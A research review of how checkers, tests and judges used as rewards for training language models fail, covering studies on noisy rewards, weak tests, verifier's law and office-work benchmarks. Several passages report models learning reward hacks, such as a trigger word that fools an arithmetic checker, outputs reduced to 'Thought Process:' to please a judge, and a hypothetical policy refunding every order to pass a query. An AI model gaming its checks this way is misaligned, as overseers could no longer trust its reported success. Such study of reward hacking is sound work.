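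Imitation before reinforcement learning can make cheating more likely. In a third experiment, only 1.2% of the rollouts the models imitated contained cheating. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Many pipelines for generated tasks also start with imitation, and some, such as Prime Intellect's *General Agent*, don't filter the rollouts by success.

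### Weak tests on real programming exercises

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied real errors rather than planted ones and found almost no harm. Zhang used MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, with the original tests as the reward in five runs and only the extra tests in another five. Each run had 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing it in writing before collecting the data.

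The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on 292 new exercises, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead of those trained on the weak tests (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Both groups of models improved on the original by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises.

The share of false positives among rewarded rollouts hardly grew either, from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end. Two other small models trained for 800 steps showed no growth, although the test could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs. Most of the others were caused by faults in the extra tests, such as rejecting correct code or using inputs that the exercise didn't allow.

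When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, both got the same advantage, so training didn't favor the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all the positive signal went to wrong programs. Even so, the policy didn't converge on one trick for passing the tests. For the exercise that produced the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without making them more common.

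Zhang's result and Egashira and colleagues' are compatible because the checkers' errors differ in how many problems they affect. A single word can make the arithmetic checker wrongly accept an answer to any question, so every question reinforces the same habit. An MBPP exercise with weak tests may accept a program that mishandles an empty list, but that mistake isn't rewarded on most other exercises. The majority-vote experiments fit this explanation, since the collapse there came from a change that every problem reinforced.

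Generated checkers could resemble either case. A bug in one task's query should do little harm, but if one model writes thousands of checkers from one prompt, they may all miss the same errors. Suppose every query in the shop checks only the order named in the task. A policy that has trouble finding the right order can cancel and refund all the customer's orders, and every query will accept the result. The policy can learn this trick even if few rollouts use it at first, because it works on every task and is easier than searching.

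Zhang's experiment doesn't rule out harm in larger models, longer training or longer tasks, and it could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 1.5 points. The paper is a single-author preprint, and language models ran the analyses and drafted the text. However, Zhang published the data and code and replicated the main training measurements with two other model families.

### Does learned cheating spread to other behaviour?

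A policy that learns to cheat its checker might also behave worse in situations unrelated to the checker. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to reward hack in coding environments the company had used in production, and then misbehaved more broadly. The model had also been fine-tuned on synthetic (machine-written) documents, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only influence on it.

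*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a much milder outcome from reinforcement learning alone. The model learned hacks that suited particular situations and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. But its general character didn't change, and the behaviour hardly spread beyond seeking success or reward where these were fairly easy to get. The same post describes an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues that used no reinforcement learning. In that experiment, models that imitated insecure code went on to give malicious advice and claim that humans should be enslaved.

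Cheating can therefore spread, but it doesn't always, and comparing these experiments can't show which condition is responsible. Zhang suggests, without having tested it, that false positives from weak tests are less likely to make cheating spread, because the accepted programs are honest attempts that happen to be wrong. If so, a policy in the shop that fakes the refund in the database would be more worrying than one that refunds the wrong amount by mistake.

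### Remedies during training

**Correcting the gradient.** If the error rates are known, training can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward *r* with

(*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p* − *n*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.2, an accepted rollout gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Correct rollouts then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values in place of GRPO's advantages.

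Another version needs only the false-negative rate, *n*. It gives each accepted rollout a weight of *n* and each rejected one *n* − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct rollouts and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −*J*, for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong rollouts less likely, which makes correct ones more likely.

If errors are random and *J* is positive, uncorrected training already moves in that direction, and Egashira and colleagues argue that the correction in effect changes the learning rate. But the correction also helped when the errors were not entirely random. In one test, Cai and colleagues made the checker accept 20% of wrong answers and reject either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before this training, 17.6% after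 training without the correction, and 31.9% after training with the version that needs only *n*.

**A second checker for rejected answers.** To catch false negatives, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They either used its verdicts directly or also used them to estimate *n* for the correction. These are the average scores on the same six benchmarks, in percent:

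| Model | Rules only | With second checker | With second checker and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The second checker alone made three of the four models worse, possibly because it accepted some wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier study in which a similar second check added 2.6 to 2.8 points, so whether such a check helps seems to depend on the setup. With the correction, the gains over the rules were consistent but small, at 1.4 to 2.4 points.

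A second checker run only on rejected answers can't remove false positives. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the corrections against errors that a policy can exploit. They also cite a study in which the correction that needs only *n* failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Answer keys based on a vote among one model's solutions can easily contain such mistakes.

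Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

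Each step had 256 rollouts, so a 500-step run needs 12,800 trusted verdicts at the lower rate and 64,000 at the higher rate. That is practical with a slow but thorough test suite, but not if a person has to inspect each result.

One method that Gupta and Joshi describe finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies cheating, and lowers the advantage of rollouts where the pattern is strong. This reduced Phi-4-mini's cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems the model solved from 1.2% to 12.0%.

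It may be more efficient to find the worst checkers before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count was a good predictor of which exercises would later reward false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 exercises. But the method needs stronger tests for comparison, which newly generated tasks usually lack.

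### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model. Most trained on mathematics, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because a faulty checker can look harmless when used to train a Qwen model. Random rewards raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on the 500 MATH questions by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Egashira and colleagues also used OLMo models and generated new sums, so their results are less open to this objection.

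In a search of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for agents that use tools or work in a repository, but no study of how the checkers' errors affect training. Agents have more opportunities to exploit a checker than a model that only writes an answer, because they can change files, databases and sometimes the scoring program. In an experiment with Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues found that their policies did better when the judge could see the changes to the database. This hints that better rewards matter for agents too. But the researchers didn't measure how often the judge was wrong with or without that information, so the experiment can't show how much a given error rate hurts an agent's performance.

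## Which valuable tasks still resist a programmatic check?

The shop's query can be fixed once someone notices that it misses order 18, because everyone agrees that the policy shouldn't cancel another customer's order. For other tasks, nobody can write down what the right verdict depends on, or find it out in time to use it in training. Most jobs include both kinds of task, so a list of professions wouldn't identify the ones that are hard to check. An accountant, for example, adds up invoices, which a program can check, and also advises a client on whether to sell the family business, which is much harder to score.

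### What makes a task hard to check

Some tasks have no agreed or written standard of success. Suppose a policy has to write a beginner's guide to a program. Experienced users may disagree about how much a beginner needs to know, and few could state the rule they apply. A generated checker would probably check that the guide mentions every command and includes some examples, so a guide that no beginner could follow might pass.

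Experts disagree even about code. In an experiment reported in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62.4% of them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer cannot be fully accurate if the right verdict varies from person to person. Task developers can avoid the problem by leaving such work out. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) used a language model to reject claims that contained words like "better" or "effective" without a measurable criterion. This filtering makes a benchmark more reliable but excludes the kind of work in the coverage gap.

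In other tasks, many results are acceptable but some are much better than others. The exam puzzle has 18 valid timetables, and its checker can treat them all alike because none is better than another. But one of the GDPval tasks is to cut a commercial from stock footage. A generated checker could measure the commercial's length and resolution and look for the product's name. If every rollout passes, dull and memorable commercials earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer the memorable ones. A researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed described the same problem in programming, where many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed.

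A task may also resist a programmatic check because its outcome takes a long time to appear or occurs outside the computer. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. A generated checker could add up the calories and vitamins, but that wouldn't show whether people who follow the diet stay healthy. If a policy proposed eight diets for each of 1,000 requests, testing them all would take 8,000 trials. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a debate transcribed by Versolexis that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than science, partly because their output is verifiable, whereas a chemist won't necessarily know whether a new compound is right.

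Some tasks are hard to check because success requires that certain harms never happen. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's email has to arrange a meeting with a supplier without revealing anything confidential. A checker can easily look up the meeting in the calendar, but to confirm that nothing leaked, it would have to examine every message and everything a reader could infer from it. A generated checker would more likely search the outgoing mail for a list of secret words. It would miss "our finance team is busy with the buyers that week", which reveals a planned sale without using any word on the list.

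Finally, checking a result can take as much skill as producing it. Wei points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A generated checker could test whether each claim has a citation and whether the cited page exists, but it would accept a claim that the page contradicts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models check answers to Sudoku and mathematics problems well relative to how well they solve them. Checking the answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

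Checking also requires knowing where to look, whether a person or a program does it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most household goods probably have faults that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Similarly, training gives a policy little incentive to avoid faults that its checker never examines.

### Wei's law

Wei turns these differences into a prediction that he calls verifier's law. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He gives five conditions that make a task verifiable:

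- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, can improve some of these conditions. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls verifiability the feature that best predicts what AI can learn to do well. His conditions, quoted in Willison (2025), are that a policy can restart the task, make many attempts and receive a reward for them.

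The mechanism is plausible because fast, accurate checks let a model learn from many more attempts. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them so far. But he notes that a benchmark that doesn't meet the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The solved benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

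A task can also be easy to check but hard to learn. A program can tell instantly whether a password opens an encrypted file, but a policy whose guesses all fail learns nothing from them. Wei's law covers only solvable tasks, which excludes some of these cases but makes the law less informative. Wei also doesn't measure verifiability or ease of training, so the claim that they are proportional remains untested.

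A better test would compare progress on two aspects of the same work, one that a program measures and one that it doesn't. Software development allows this comparison because projects have both automated tests and maintainers who decide whether a patch is good enough.

### Working code that maintainers reject

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. It passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches in detail, and none was ready to merge.

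Only 4 of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and one didn't do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that fixing each patch would take 26 minutes on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work. The sample was tiny, the reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. Some of the faults were also easy to check automatically. Standard programs can detect bad formatting, for example, but the tests that scored these patches didn't cover it.

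In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

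METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

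The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit.

A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 pull requests by AI agents and found that whether they are merged also depends on how a project organizes its work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects, with little sign of this at the time of merging. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 9 of 30 merged patches meant to make programs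 faster brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

A patch for a security bug can pass a test without fixing the bug. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 real bugs from 84 projects. Each came with an input that triggered the bug, usually by crashing the program, and with tests that the developers had added when they fixed it.

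A bug made PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crash when the endpoints were 9.9 and an empty list. The developers fixed the crash and made sure that range() still accepted a number together with a digit stored as text, such as 9.9 and "0". A more defensive patch could return an error for both combinations. It would stop the crash and pass all the older tests, but only the developers' new test would detect that it breaks a legitimate use of the function.

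Le and colleagues gave all the bugs to three models, with these results in percent:

| Model | Fault no longer triggered | Developers' tests passed | Patches that stop the fault but fail those tests, as a share of all that stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 43.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 60.7 | 32.7 |

Even with the best model, about a third of the patches that stopped the fault failed the developers' tests. Some of these patches may still be good. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests may be too narrow, and OpenAI's audits found many such tests in SWE-bench. Each figure comes from a single run.

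In another experiment, Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 the code that triggered each of 62 bugs in Go projects. The share of patches that stopped the fault rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Seeing the code that the simpler check would run helped the model pass that check much more than it improved the patches.

These studies support only part of Wei's law. Models do worse on the aspects of programming that are harder to check, but it isn't clear that they improve more slowly on them. Le and colleagues say that success on the developers' tests rose much more slowly than success at stopping the fault, but between the oldest and newest model it rose by more, 16.9 percentage points compared with 12.5. Their description fits better if progress is measured by the share of failures eliminated, which was 30% for the developers'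 tests and 56% for stopping the fault.

In METR's 2026 study, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Anthropic may have trained for quality in some other way, such as with judges, or skills learned on checkable tasks may have carried over.

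### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Optimists reply that a task without a single check can often be split into parts that have one. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, points out that a check can apply to part of a problem even if nothing can verify the whole. The most detailed example is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, start with the question of whether a maintainer would merge a patch, and divide it into smaller ones:

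- Does the patch work without breaking anything else, and does it follow the project's formatting rules? Tests and other programs check this.
- Do the agent's own tests detect the bug? The scoring program runs them on the original code, where they must fail.
- Does the patch change only what it needs to? Limits on the files and the number of lines cover most of this.
- Is the code readable and well designed? A language model scores this part.

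*Merged, Not Measured* reports that the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged patches also passed on the unfixed code. Asking the second question would have caught this problem. FrontierCode also reduces false negatives by having a language model adapt its tests to the names a patch uses. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and the others earn a weighted total.

Splitting the question can even capture some matters of taste. One FrontierCode task is to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints every warning in a program. For a multi-line warning, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The result looks identical on the screen, so it would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, the lines of one warning will end up in different places. The maintainer made it an essential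 requirement that the whole warning go through the function. Once someone thinks of that requirement, a program could probably check it.

Finding such requirements takes a lot of expert work. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, whereas SWE-smith's tasks cost a few cents. The maintainers also tested each task by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and to fail with a good one, much like *UI-Mate*'s probes. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so these scores are out of date. They are also benchmark scores, which don't show whether training on such a list of requirements would make a model write better code.

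Splitting a task into separate requirements works less well when the value of the result depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose a shop's apology for a cancelled kettle order must mention the kettle, confirm the $40 refund, contain the word "sorry" and stay under 100 words. "Sorry. Kettle cancelled. $40 refunded." meets every requirement, but few customers would find it considerate. An essay can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving out the most important fact. Adding requirements would help with the failures that people anticipated, but training would still reward the policy for finding others.

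The list also depends on who writes it. Alperen Keles, whose essay Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. Some tasks also can't be split usefully. Separate checks on the bison diet's calories, vitamins and price, even taken together, are not evidence about its effect on health.

### Not yet, or never?

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* separates tasks that lack information from tasks on which people would disagree even with full information. A task is of the first kind if the right answer becomes clear once the checker has an answer key or a fuller specification. Much of the software work that still resists checking is of this kind, since someone can write down which inputs range() should accept and which files a patch may change. The same is true of many office tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that training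 on work such as expense reports and customer records would grow quickly, because AI companies want tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable.

Writing the missing checks may also become faster. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent tried to build a system for scoring work on websites and desktop programs. The agent reached 70% of the quality of an expert's system in 5% of the time, but had trouble finding the design decisions that most improved the expert's system.

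Some tasks, such as designing a diet for long-term health, have a right answer, but it comes too slowly to reward thousands of rollouts. A checker could use past trials to score diets that researchers have already tested, but not new ones. If researchers found an early measurement that reliably predicted long-term health, a checker could use that instead, provided the policy couldn't learn to improve the measurement without improving health.

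More information won't settle a real difference in taste. *What Info Is Verifiable?* describes a similar problem in economics, where people can insure themselves against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish only whether it rained. A developer can still create a checkable task by deciding whose opinion counts, as FrontierCode does with each project's maintainers. But the policy then learns to satisfy those maintainers, and others may want something different.

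The most lasting problem may be checking for harms that could happen anywhere. In a closed environment like the shop, a checker can compare the whole database before and after the rollout. But it can't check everything a supplier might infer from an email, and checking for known harms can't show that the policy avoided the ones nobody thought of.

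## How much of the judge's work do generated checkers take over?

Judges score tasks that are hard to check with a program, but many pipelines designed to provide verifiable rewards also use them. Some judges filter tasks. For *SWE-rebench V2*, three language models flag unclear issues, and for *SWE-Universe*, a model rejects test scripts that never run the code. Other judges check whether an apparent success is a hack. Zhong, Segal and colleagues needed a judge for this because the checker had accepted every rollout in question. In some pipelines, a judge also sets the reward. Agent-World uses one when a task has no checking script, and Agent World Model uses one for every task.

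Mistakes do more harm at some of these points than at others. A filter that drops a sound task wastes a few cents of generated work, while a judge that sets the reward passes its mistakes on to the policy, as a faulty checker does.

### When the code reports and the judge decides

In Agent World Model, GPT-5 decides whether the policy completed the task when a rollout ends normally, and the checking function only reports what changed in the database. This is despite the scenarios being services that mainly store and change records, which should be easy to check with code. If the policy calls a tool that doesn't exist or gets the format wrong, a rule ends the rollout with a reward of −1, without a judgment from GPT-5.

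Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this. The database may not contain everything that determines success, and generated applications sometimes fail in ways that make a strict check give the wrong result, for example when a tool times out or updates only some of the records. A judge that reads only the rollout, on the other hand, can't see what really changed.

In one of their examples, the policy had to create a routine. The database looked the same before and after, so a check for a new record would have reported a failure, but the judge concluded from the rollout that the request had succeeded. In another, a tool error led the policy to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. The tool calls succeeded, so a judge without the code's report could have accepted the result, but the code showed that the original event was unchanged. The first example is less reassuring, because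 a failed request would also leave the database unchanged, so only the judge's reading of the rollout distinguishes success from failure.

A judge can also notice faults that don't show in the final state. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, mentions brittle shortcuts, skipped validation and false reports about the result.

Wang and colleagues trained models with each source of reward. All scores are percentages:

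| Model size | Benchmark | Before training | Judge alone | Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| | τ²-bench | 15.8 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
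| | τ²-bench | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| | MCP-Universe | 8.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

Combining code and the judge was best or tied for best in every comparison. Wang and colleagues call the judge alone the weakest option, but it beat code alone in six of the nine comparisons, and the average difference was about a tenth of a point. Code was clearly better for the 8-billion-parameter model on BFCLv3, while the two were about equal for the largest model. On τ²-bench, training with either one alone left the largest model worse than before.

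The comparison may be slightly unfair to code, because the code-only reward was always 1 or 0, while the judge could presumably still give 0.1 for partial completion.

Developers would save little by removing the judge. GPT-5's verdicts cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts, or less than 0.2 cents each. A bigger concern is that GPT-5 also wrote the tasks, applications, checking functions and descriptions of success, so if it misread a task at the start, it may well repeat the mistake as the judge.

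Wang and colleagues tested how reliable such verdicts are by having three other models judge 100 rollouts five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times for 90.8% of the rollouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 82.0% and Qwen3.5 for 76.3%. These figures measure only consistency, and measuring accuracy would require comparing the verdicts with correct ones.

### WorkForge's checks on office work

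Office work often ends with a report, spreadsheet or presentation, and many different versions could be good. WorkForge, a system from Tencent and Fudan University, generates checks for such work. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (October 2026) describes how the system produced 16,665 tasks in 40 fields.

Human experts describe workflows from their own jobs, including the files each workflow needs, the decisions it involves and the document it should produce. For example, a teacher might compare students' answers with an answer key, group the mistakes and write explanations based on the teaching materials. An agent then searches the web for real files that fit the workflow and keeps their original folder structure. The average workspace holds 42 files, 5.4 times as many as when a language model invented the files for the same workflows.

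Next, WorkForge inspects the files and records facts about them. It uses the workflow and these facts to write an instruction and a hidden solution plan, then checks the plan's main claims against the files. Finally, it writes about 22 scoring criteria per task. A program tests the exact requirements, and its score is the share of them that the result meets. A judge rates the result from 0 to 10 on each of the other criteria, and WorkForge converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. Because the criteria are based on recorded facts, they are less likely to require something that the files don't support.

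In one finance task, an investment committee wants to know whether several well-known investment strategies still earn extra returns, and in which parts of the world. The workspace has 297 data files, and the policy must deliver a presentation, a workbook and a cleaned data file. WorkForge had treated all the international data as starting in July 1990, but corrected this while inspecting the files, because one emerging-markets file starts a year earlier.

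A program scores 8 of this task's 23 criteria. One check confirms that the workbook is valid and has at least one sheet with data. Another looks for the value 198907, meaning July 1989, together with words such as "Emerging" and "start". The judge scores the other 15, including whether the analysis compares regions over the same period.

A program could take over some of the judge's criteria. For example, the judge checks whether the cleaned file has fields for date, region, factor and return, which a few lines of code could do. The judge also checks whether the policy treated −99.99 and −999 as missing data, and a program could at least search the cleaned file for those values. But some of the program's criteria might be safer with a judge. The search for 198907 would probably accept a sentence saying that the emerging-market data did *not* start then.

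### What training on WorkForge's tasks achieved

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train two Qwen models to imitate the open model GLM-5.3's rollouts on the tasks. A 35-billion-parameter base model improved from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, and from 5.0 to 21.3 on APEX-Agents, another test of office work.

Much of that gain probably came from learning to work as an agent at all, because a base model has had little training in this. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained as an agent improved only from 79.4 to 82.4 on GDPval.

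The GDPval test also covers only part of the benchmark. The researchers left out 19 of its 220 public tasks, including four from film and video editors, because the tasks involved images, sound or video. They also used the benchmark's written criteria instead of asking whether the result was as good as a professional's. About 87% of those criteria concern whether the result has the right content, and about 2% its reasoning or argument.

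WorkForge's selection experiment tested the two kinds of score more directly. The researchers made three training sets of 1,000 rollouts from the same pool. They required a score of at least 0.7 from the judge for the first set and from the program for the second. For the third, the average of the two scores had to reach 0.7. The table shows how the base model performed after training on each set, with Agents' Last Exam as a test of long, difficult tasks:

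| Rollouts chosen by | Agents' Last Exam, score | Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed (%) | APEX-Agents, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Judge | 15.6 | 4.8 | 11.2 |
| Program | 14.9 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Average of both | 22.1 | 11.4 | 15.4 |

In a separate experiment, training on 1,000 rollouts picked at random gave a score of about 15.7 on Agents' Last Exam. Selecting rollouts by either score alone was therefore apparently no better than picking them at random, while combining the two scores helped considerably. This agrees with Agent World Model's result, although this experiment used the scores to choose training examples and Agent World Model used them as rewards.

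The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers report one result per set and, judging by the percentages, the models passed 5, 5 and 12 of about 105 tasks. The rollouts also came from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Models trained on Claude Code rollouts scored about 8 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, which the researchers also ran in Claude Code. If the third set contained more of those rollouts, that could explain part of its lead on this benchmark, but not its lead on APEX-Agents, where training on OpenClaw rollouts worked slightly better.

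Like other imitation experiments, this one gives little evidence of how reliable the checks would be as rewards. A policy trained with reinforcement learning might learn that mentioning 198907 earns credit and start mentioning other expected values too.

### Large gains without outcome checkers

Imitation can improve a model's office work even when the tasks have no checkers. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 tasks covering 612 occupations and describe no outcome checker for individual tasks. Instead, one language model attempts each task and reports missing or contradictory information, and another repairs the materials. A further review checks that the repair hasn't done work meant for the policy.

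GLM-5.3 then carried out the tasks. Zeng and colleagues removed rollouts that repeated themselves or lacked a substantial result, but compared the quality of finished work only for the 5% of tasks with the longest rollouts. After training on this data, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's rating on GDPval-AA rose from 879 to 1565. This version of GDPval uses a judge to compare pairs of results and converts the outcomes into chess-style ratings.

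On the same 30,000 tasks, imitating GLM-5.3 led to a rating 235 points higher than imitating a DeepSeek model. Better planning and repair of the tasks added 81 points in a comparison with 5,000 tasks per version. WorkForge's gain on GDPval may therefore come more from GLM-5.3 than from the generated checks.

### A wrong verdict or a wrong rubric

Suppose the rubric for the shop's apology requires the message to confirm the $40 refund, and a judge accepts a message that gives the amount as $14. A program that checks the amount could prevent this mistake. But if the rubric has no criterion for whether the message is considerate, the reward can be wrong even when every verdict is correct, and replacing the judge with a program that applies the same criteria would not fix that.

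Gupta and Joshi describe a study that found both kinds of error. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones. When a policy trained with the weak medical judge, the share of wrong verdicts among newly credited criteria grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% of the prompts. The policy had apparently learned to satisfy criteria that missed much of what makes an answer good, though the judges without a rubric could also be wrong.

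Better source material can improve a rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while policies trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. WorkForge's recorded facts should help similarly by preventing criteria that contradict the files, but they can't reveal a criterion that everyone forgot. WorkForge also acknowledges that experts did little to calibrate its scoring.

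A program can still prevent some serious judge errors. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase introducing reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". A program that compared the answer with a known value would have rejected these outputs.

### Which work has moved to programs?

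Programs have replaced judges most completely where success is a definite state that the developer can inspect, as on recreated websites and in *UI-Mate*'s desktop tasks. Contest problems and puzzles had little need for judges in the first place, so generation mainly increased their number. For other kinds of work, the change is partial:

| Kind of task | What a program can score | What a judge often still does |
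|---|---|---|
| Contest problems and puzzles | The whole result | Reviews some generated tasks |
| Bug fixes | Whether the tests pass | Screens tasks, looks for hacks, assesses readability |
| Website and desktop tasks with a definite result | The final state | Scores tasks on live sites |
| Requests in generated applications | Changes to the database | Makes the final decision in some pipelines |
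| Questions taken from text | The chosen option or an exact answer | Compares answers with different wording |
| Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | Whether files are valid and contain certain values | Assesses the analysis and presentation |
| Apologies and advice | Length and required details | Assesses tone and usefulness |

Nobody seems to have measured how much valuable work each row represents, or what share of that work programs now score. Even for a single task, the share depends on how one counts. In WorkForge's finance task, a program scores 8 of 23 criteria, or 35%. But the selection experiment weighted the program's and the judge's scores equally, which would make the program's score count for half the result. WorkForge gives no such split for its tasks as a whole.

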